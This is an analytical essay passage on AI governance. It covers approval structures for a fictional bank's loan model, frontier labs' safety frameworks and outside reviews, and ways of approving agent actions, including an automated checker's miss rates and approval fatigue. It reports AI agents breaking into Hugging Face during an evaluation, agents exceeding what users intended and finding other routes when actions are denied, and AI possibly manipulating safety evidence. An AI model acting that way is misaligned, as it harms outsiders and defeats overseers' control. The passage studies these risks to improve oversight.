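The cost is much heavier for a small firm. Suppose an outside tester charges €1,000 a day, or €15,000 for a 15-day test. At a 5.2% default rate, the invented bank's loans earn €480 each on average, or about €40 million a year on 84,000 loans. The test costs less than 0.1% of that. A lender that makes 50 such loans a month earns €288,000 a year before its other costs, and the same test costs about 5% of that. Small firms may also be under pressure to adopt AI before they have the skills to govern it, as consortium members observed in February.

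A small firm can save money by matching the review to the risk. A 2024 MAS paper on AI at banks describes independent validation or peer review before launch, depending on how material the risk is, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*. A colleague who didn't build a tool could review it if a mistake would do little harm, and the firm could pay an outsider to review the few tools that seriously affect people. If only two people are available, one should build the tool and the other should approve it after running her own tests on files the builder hasn't seen.

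### One owner, a committee, a chief AI officer or three lines

The simplest structure is to name one decision owner for each system, so that a customer or auditor knows whom to ask. An owner without real control can become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she could not prevent. Even an owner with real control may overlook faults in a system she asked for.

The Australian Government asks its agencies to identify who is responsible for using the AI's output, who for monitoring the system's performance, and who for governing its data. It recommends that one person not hold all three roles where feasible, and it wants each role filled by someone with enough seniority and skill. At the invented bank, these people could be the head of lending, the head of credit quality and a data manager.

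In the case of the faulty feed that recorded zero income for every self-employed applicant, the data manager would answer for the feed and the head of credit quality for how long it took to notice the fault. The head of lending would answer for the refusals, including the decision to keep sending them once she knew. This division is clearer than making her responsible for everything, but none of the three has the role of approver. An agency still has to decide whose decision stands if the monitor wants to stop the system and the user wants to keep it running.

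NIST's framework is less specific. Item Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. It covers arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous. An organisation could satisfy the item with the Australian split or a different one, so it is more useful as a reminder to write the roles down than as a guide to what they should be.

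A committee brings in people who notice different things, such as a lawyer and a security specialist. But it also brings back the problem of many hands, because each member can assume that someone else checked the difficult part. Committees can be slow too. If one meets every four weeks, a project waits two weeks on average at each gate, or six weeks for three gates. One remedy is to have the committee advise and its chair decide, with any dissent recorded in the minutes.

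A chief AI officer can keep one inventory of AI systems and build up expertise that separate departments lack. But organisations often expect the same person to promote AI and to restrain it. The White House memorandum on AI in US federal agencies, for example, tells chief AI officers to promote AI and also lets them waive the required safeguards. A chief AI officer who has adoption targets shouldn't make the final decision on approval.

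Banks usually fit such roles into three lines of defence. The business takes and manages the risk, a separate risk function checks it, and internal audit checks both. At the invented bank, the head of lending is in the first line, and the chief risk officer and testing team are in the second. But once the chief risk officer has approved a model, she has a stake in its success, so internal audit should examine her approvals as well as the head of lending's results.

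In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that front-line staff could leave risk to people with less status and information. Its call for senior bankers to be personally accountable led to the regime UK banks have now.

An organization could combine these structures by having a single owner who answers for results, a separate approver, and a committee that advises the approver. This would avoid most of the problems above but require more meetings.

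### What financial supervisors have found and asked for

Between May and August 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that about half had dedicated AI policies or committees, and some were appointing chief AI officers. The banks were still working to ensure that their second and third lines of defence oversaw AI adequately, and the supervisors thought this oversight might need further development.

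The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) shows that approval gates have become common. Every bank preparing for the AI Act had an inventory and a set process for putting AI models into use. Some gave staff in the first or second line of defence the right to veto AI uses. None let a model keep learning after launch, which makes it easier to know which version the bank approved.

The banks looked weaker on independent review. Eight of the 13 had assessed whether their AI systems complied with the AI Act, but they typically relied on the developers' own judgement or on whether the bank's policies covered the Act's requirements. Few banks had explicit fallback procedures in case their fraud-detection AI failed.

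The banks supplied this information themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. The ECB also notes that nobody has yet measured how effective the new arrangements are. So the workshops are good evidence of what these banks have set up, but they can't show whether a committee catches more faults than a single owner.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can penalise her personally.

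TSB, a British bank, is an example from before the current wave of AI. In April 2018 it moved most of its customers' data to a new computer system in one weekend, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready. A head of lending who accepts a software company's word that its model works takes a similar risk.

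The UK has no separate regime for AI in banks. A summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists no new AI rules from the Financial Conduct Authority, because existing rules, including the senior managers regime, already apply. The authority has indicated it will publish examples of good and bad practice around the end of 2026, which may cover AI. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a reply to a parliamentary committee, defends this approach as "flexible, outcomes-focussed and effective". But the approach leaves managers to guess which steps count as reasonable for a model whose workings nobody fully understands. Participants in the Bank's roundtables suggested putting more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

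Singapore has been more explicit. In its final guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that other companies supply (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*), so a bank would still answer for a faulty loan model from a supplier.

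The guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank may therefore have to show who is accountable a year before it has to show that its testing meets the guidelines. Tan reports that MAS will consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

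In April 2026, three US bank regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, issued guidance on model risk that covers testing, monitoring, governance and products from suppliers. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

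Banks' use of generative AI and agents still comes under the general expectations for risk management and governance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. But the new guidance doesn't specify what evidence a bank should demand before it approves an agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort this out themselves. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for views on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

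The US definition of a model may also leave out the program that compares each estimate with the 10% line. The definition covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, which would include the invented bank's scoring model. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules and has no such theory behind it. The program follows a fixed rule, though the bank did use an economic argument to choose the line. Moving the line from 10% to 18% could change more decisions than replacing the model, so the bank should put the threshold through the same approval gates.

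### Whether overall accountability can replace case-by-case review

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned how much a human in the loop can do to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

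The invented bank's test results support their view. A loan officer who reads one temporary worker's file can't see that 220 temporary workers defaulted when the model predicted 140. Someone has to look at thousands of loans together to find that fault, and fixing it takes authority over the whole process. Reviewing individual outputs also becomes harder as AI systems act faster and take more steps. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop.

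Many banks and regulators still rely on human review, however. The ECB found that a human in the loop "remains central" at the 13 banks, with more human oversight for larger or riskier decisions. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), the FSB's own June 2026 consultation report includes human oversight among its 12 sound practices for AI. Data protection law also gives people rights that aren't satisfied by making a manager accountable for the whole process. For example, a refused applicant who has a signed contract for a better job needs someone to read it.

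The two sides may mean different things by human review. At some of the ECB's 13 banks, the human in the loop only explained credit decisions to customers who asked. Those explanations did not check the decisions, so the officials would be right to give them little weight. Consortium members took a middle position in June. They observed that firms widely rely on a human in the loop but that it may not be practical everywhere, and they suggested more testing of how systems respond to unexpected inputs.

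The officials are probably right that case-by-case review shouldn't be the main safeguard when a system makes thousands of decisions. But a manager who is accountable for the whole process usually has to answer only after the harm has happened, and she still needs evidence from individual cases to find out what is going wrong. The invented bank could reasonably stop reviewing some clear refusals if tests with planted errors showed that officers rarely catch mistakes in them, as long as it kept reviewing a random sample and hearing appeals.

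### An approval record for the loan model

This record for the invented bank fits on one page. It approves only the limited launch, so the chief risk officer must sign again before the model scores every application.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Default-risk model, version 1.0, from an outside supplier; inventory number 14 |
| Approved use | Personal loans only; no use in marketing, mortgages or debt collection |
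| Risk rating | High: errors can deny people credit or leave them with debts they can't repay, and nobody reads most approvals |
| Decision owner | Head of lending, by name |
| Monitoring and data | Head of credit quality; data manager |
| Builder, tester, approver | Supplier; testing team; chief risk officer |
| Evidence | 20,000 past loans: 1,040 defaults predicted, 1,048 actual |
| Known weaknesses | Underestimates risk for temporary workers (140 predicted, 220 actual); no test on people whom the old method refused |
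| Conditions before launch | Multiply estimates for temporary workers by 11/7 and confirm the correction on other loans; supplier agrees to 30 days' notice of updates |
| Human role | Officers confirm clear refusals and decide uncertain cases without seeing the estimate; a supervisor can stop automatic approvals |
| Launch limit | 1,000 applications a month for three months, then one month to count missed first payments |
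| Monthly checks | Ten planted errors per officer; separate samples of overrides and agreements; results for temporary workers |
| Suspension | Any officer may stop the model; it stops automatically after five overrides in a day for the same data error, or if more than 60 borrowers from the launch miss their first payment |
| Fallback | The old scoring method, which the bank tests every three months |
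| Fresh approval needed for | A new data source, product or threshold; fewer loan officers; any update that changes more than 1% of decisions on the test files |
| Objections | The testing team wanted a six-month launch. The chief risk officer chose three months because missed first payments would reveal a serious fault by then |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature, unless the chief risk officer renews it |
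| Signatures | Chief risk officer, to approve; head of lending, to accept the conditions |

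## Who approves new models at the companies that build them

The chief risk officer at the invented bank decides whether to use a model that another company has already chosen to build and sell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, first decide whether to keep training a model, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. Each publishes a framework for handling the most severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control.

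### How each company decides

Experts at Anthropic write a risk report every three to six months. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), other employees look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

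The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when "marginal risk" plays "a major role" in Anthropic's case for going ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Requiring their approval here is sensible, since a company could use the argument to justify copying its least careful rival. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether the argument's role was major. So one of the two people whose power this approval would limit may decide whether the board gets a vote.

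OpenAI separates the reviewer from the decision-maker more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Leaders can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". They appoint its members for one-year terms. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

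It's less clear who writes the reports, because the framework's appendix on decision-making doesn't assign them to any team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. An outsider can't tell from the appendix how much disbanding the team would matter.

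Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says more about the conditions for releasing a model than about who approves the release. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if they differ enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. If the model reaches a "critical capability level", the company also prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A footnote lets "the appropriate governance function" waive the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, but doesn't identify that function. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and notes that it still relies on internal judgement.

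The table marks as "unstated" anything the companies leave open. The Google DeepMind column covers its rules for assessing and accepting risk.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk assessment | Internal experts | Staff; team unstated | Staff, with outside experts as needed; team unstated |
| Who reviews it | Other employees, usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Unstated |
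| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; unstated what happens if they disagree | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | "Appropriate governance function" for some limited releases; otherwise unstated |
| Who can overrule it | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central; unstated whether they can reverse other decisions | Board | Unstated |
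| Condition for further training | The same two people decide on development plans | Extra safeguards if a model reaches the "Critical" level | Adequate security if a model reaches a listed capability level |
| Condition for internal use | Public analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risks | Review of agents that substantially advance the frontier | Acceptable remaining risk, for high-risk internal use of models that are good at AI research |
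| Condition for release | Public analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Review of every frontier model, with safeguards from the "High" level up | Assessment before the first release |
| What staff can do if they disagree | Comment on the draft; report breaches anonymously | Raise concerns, which the company must investigate; unstated whether this delays a launch | Unstated |

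An employee may also think that the company followed its policy but reached the wrong conclusion. At Anthropic, her comments on the draft go to the two decision-makers and then to the board and the trust, so her objection at least reaches people who didn't make the decision. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted final report. If she reports a breach by the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among the recipients. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. But neither company promises that an objection will delay a release, whereas any loan officer at the invented bank can halt its model.

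### From a promise to pause to a judgement

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave its leaders less choice. They committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

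Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should. It also promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise would not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

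A serious argument for this flexibility is that a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. The drawback is that the people who approve a model now also judge whether competition justifies approving it, and they run companies that profit if they decide it does.

### Internal use can begin months before release

According to its own risk report, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally on 15 July 2026. A model can do damage without being released, because it may write the company's code, run experiments and have access to systems that no customer can reach.

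If a model could help someone carry out an attack, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only for external release. If the model is very good at AI research, the company also requires them for high-risk internal use, though not for further development. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the extension to large-scale internal use in September 2025 because such use "can also pose risk". Exempting internal use from the safeguards against misuse is reasonable if the likely attacker is a customer, but harder to defend if the attacker could be an employee. The company does, however, require security for the model itself at every stage.

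Anthropic's public checks on internal use of its models mostly happen after that use has begun. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model in the meantime. If internal use of such a model began between two risk reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to allow that use and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is useful for learning from mistakes, but it doesn't require approval before use begins.

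In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under this framework, a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The document doesn't identify who gives that approval, though it names OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU as the companies that must comply with the law. For decisions about deployment, it refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*.

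### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In 2025 OpenAI had no model at the "Critical" level, the highest in its *Preparedness Framework*, and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which meant the model had reached that level before the company made the update it had expected to make first.

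OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the statement. OpenAI explains why it paused but doesn't say who ordered the pause or who would decide when the largest run could start.

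The same statement includes an unusually clear rule for stopping work. If automated monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So the default is to pause when they are unsure, and nobody has to persuade the others first. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the research team thinks the alarm is false and the security team disagrees.

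The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and missed some training runs in which models used tools. The new monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by roughly 20%, which gives managers a reason to narrow the monitoring later.

Since then, OpenAI has moved towards requiring approval before training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing the framework for this. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and external release. Documentation gives an approver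 something to reject, but it will only work as an approval requirement if training can't continue until somebody has signed.

### How much of the development people still do

Internal use also matters because AI models now help build their successors. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

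By that figure, about 120 of every 1,000 changes needed no steering or contribution from anyone. The other 880 could include changes an engineer designed and changes where an engineer only corrected a single instruction. The figure doesn't show whether anybody checked the 120, or whether the people involved in the 880 caught any mistakes. It also counts every change equally, although one bad change to the code that scores safety tests could matter more than hundreds of changes to a website.

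The company's position may also be shifting. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

Anthropic has set a threshold at which automated research would call for much stronger protection. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress is running at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly one of the reasons.

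Anthropic acknowledges that by then, AI systems might do much of the research behind the risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still sign every report, but they would depend on AI systems for the facts about the models. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems. It also plans to test its auditing methods by attacking them, which is similar to planting errors in a loan officer's files.

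### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive has normally made the decision by then, so a bad review can't block it, though it can embarrass the company.

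METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR (2026) later updated its review to reflect planned changes and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. The review seems to have improved the argument, though it was not a condition for using the model.

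The second review, which METR published on 20 October 2026, covers Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

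That makes the low-risk conclusion a poor basis for approving the next model. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, each increase in capability weakens the reason to believe it is safe. Anthropic would need better evidence about its models' goals, or better safeguards, to reach the same conclusion about a much stronger model.

The October review also shows why reviewers need confidential material. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the material for an unflattering review.

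OpenAI's commitment to outside checks is looser. If the company thinks a release needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and its Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

### Giving the power to say no to someone else

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further than his company's policy does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

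The waiting period would apply to internal use, where the companies' own rules are weakest. Currently, a developer can use a new model to help develop its successor before outsiders know the model exists. A wait of two or three months would give evaluators time to test the model first, although METR's October review came out more than three months after the date Anthropic's report covered.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The charge has some merit, because a large lab can easily pay for assessments and make room for evaluators, while a start-up may struggle to do either. But a power to block training would most constrain the companies with the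 strongest models, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would give the leader's rivals time to catch up. The charge would be more persuasive if the rules also applied to small developers whose models pose little risk, but Anthropic's policy says regulators should try to spare them unnecessary burdens.

Safety advocates have the opposite complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. They called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under it, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that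 it would rewrite it.

The court requirement is probably the most important of these because it determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. METR thought Anthropic's models were probably safe but found the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. If a developer had to prove its model safe before using it, evidence like that might not be enough. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to prove imminent catastrophe. The same evidence certainly wouldn't prove that, so the model would go ahead. Anthropic's policy seems closer to making developers prove safety, since it says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

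A government with the power to block models could misuse that power, or lack the experts to use it well. A right to appeal to a court would limit misuse without requiring the government to prove an imminent catastrophe before blocking a model.

### Who answers when an agent causes harm during testing

During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is an early test of who is responsible for the actions of AI agents.

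Because "foreseeable" refers to what the company should have expected, OpenAI could be at fault even if none of its employees wanted or ordered the break-in. The state has also sued the company, which chose the safeguards, whereas in the Uber case prosecutors charged only the test driver.

The suit concerns harm to an outsider before any release, so a review held only before a public launch would have come too late to prevent it. If California wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to name someone who must approve internal tests of powerful agents. If California loses because the court finds that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the attack, the next developer will find that defence harder to use, since the July break-in is now public.

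## Approving the actions of AI agents

A loan officer at the hypothetical bank receives one recommendation per file and makes one decision about it, whereas an AI agent can make hundreds of decisions before anyone sees a result.

Suppose an engineer at the bank asks an agent to repair the data feed that recorded zero income for self-employed applicants. The agent takes 200 actions. It reads or searches files 150 times, edits the feed's code 40 times and does ten other things, including overwriting the incomes of 1,200 applicants and emailing the supplier. Most of these actions hardly matter, but overwriting the incomes matters a lot because loan officers may already have corrected some of them by hand.

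If each of the 200 actions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The engineer could approve every action herself, but at 20 seconds each that would take more than an hour.

### Ways to divide an agent's decisions

An engineer who approves each of an agent's actions may not see the information she needs in the request on her screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involve both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user sees only the script's name, not what it will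 delete.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside that action. At the invented bank, the agent might have permission to read customer records, save a file and email the supplier. Someone who approves these steps one at a time could miss that together they send customers' data out of the bank.

The engineer could instead approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as one decision that replaces step-by-step prompts, and some products let the user attach comments or changes. If the plan included "recalculate income for all self-employed applicants", she could tell the agent to skip the ones that officers had corrected. But a plan doesn't list every command, and the agent may improvise when a step fails.

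The bank could also set limits in advance, for instance by letting the agent read the customer database but not write to it. This works well for actions the agent should never take, but less well for actions that are usually fine, because agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found. Agents also look for another way to get the same result when someone denies a request, so blocking one action may not prevent its effect.

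People can also write limits that are too loose. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards takes the least attention. It suits changes that are easy to undo, such as edits to code when the bank keeps the old version, but not actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Reviewers also need a record of what the agent did, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited agents' actions. It recommends checking actions separately from code. For example, a review of the feed's new code wouldn't reveal an email that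 the agent sent while writing it.

### How an automated checker decides

The remaining option is to have a second AI model approve the actions. Claude Code does this in auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains an early version in detail.

Most actions never reach the checker. The agent can read and search files automatically, and it can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse those edits. In the hypothetical repair, this would cover up to 190 of the 200 actions. The checker examines the rest, first with a quick yes-or-no test that errs towards blocking, then with slower reasoning about any action that fails the test.

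The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision. The checker interprets permission narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. When the checker blocks an action, the agent must look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it must stop and ask a person.

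Anthropic tested this version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. On ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

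### People and the checker on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users and published data to support the change. Users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate for prompts suggests that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show that, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts. The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, because people must be reading at least some plans to reject that many. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

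The stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, a planted error like the wrong refusals in the loan officers' files. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the checker on the same commands.

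The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker stopped 937 (89%). The checker stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the checker missed.

| | Checker stopped it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the checker, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, only six more than with the checker alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker also caught, but only 5% of the ones it missed.

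This is good evidence against relying on a bored person to click through prompts, but much weaker evidence about a developer who is responsible for the system she is working on. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and probably knew less about which commands belonged there. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. Some of the 52 actions in Anthropic's earlier test were included because employees had refused them during real work, so people do catch some of these mistakes.

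The figure of 943 also depends on people behaving the same way with a checker beside them. They might relax, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seemed to do with a more accurate tool, or they might do better if the checker sent them only a few suspicious commands. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it can't show how much safe work the people or the checker would have blocked.

Anthropic, which sells the product, also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of artificial projects, but users had chosen their own mode. If they chose manual approval for riskier work, that could explain some of the difference.

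### More prompts can mean less protection

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random. But a decline fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate.

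*Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers not to build software that treats repeated approval of the same kind of action as a sign of trust in the agent, because the person approving may be tired or in a hurry.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems that supervise the same agent. One sends five actions a day to a person, and the other sends five hundred. The paper argues that the second can be less safe, even though it involves more human oversight.

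To see how that could happen using Anthropic's percentages, suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops one every four days. Now suppose a filter sends her only five actions a day, three of them dangerous. If she catches 17% of those, she stops about one every two days. She would still stop more with the filter than without it if it sent her only two of the five dangerous actions, but not if it sent her only one. Even with the filter, most of the dangerous actions go through, so the reviewer shouldn't be the only safeguard.

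Many experienced users now watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving each step, which puts them on the loop. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approval but interrupted it more often. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch and interrupt pay less attention to the approval requests they still receive.

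Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every action when he works on live systems. At the health company Garner, a manager set the checker not to approve emails or messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't typical, but their exceptions make sense because the actions are hard to reverse or affect someone else.

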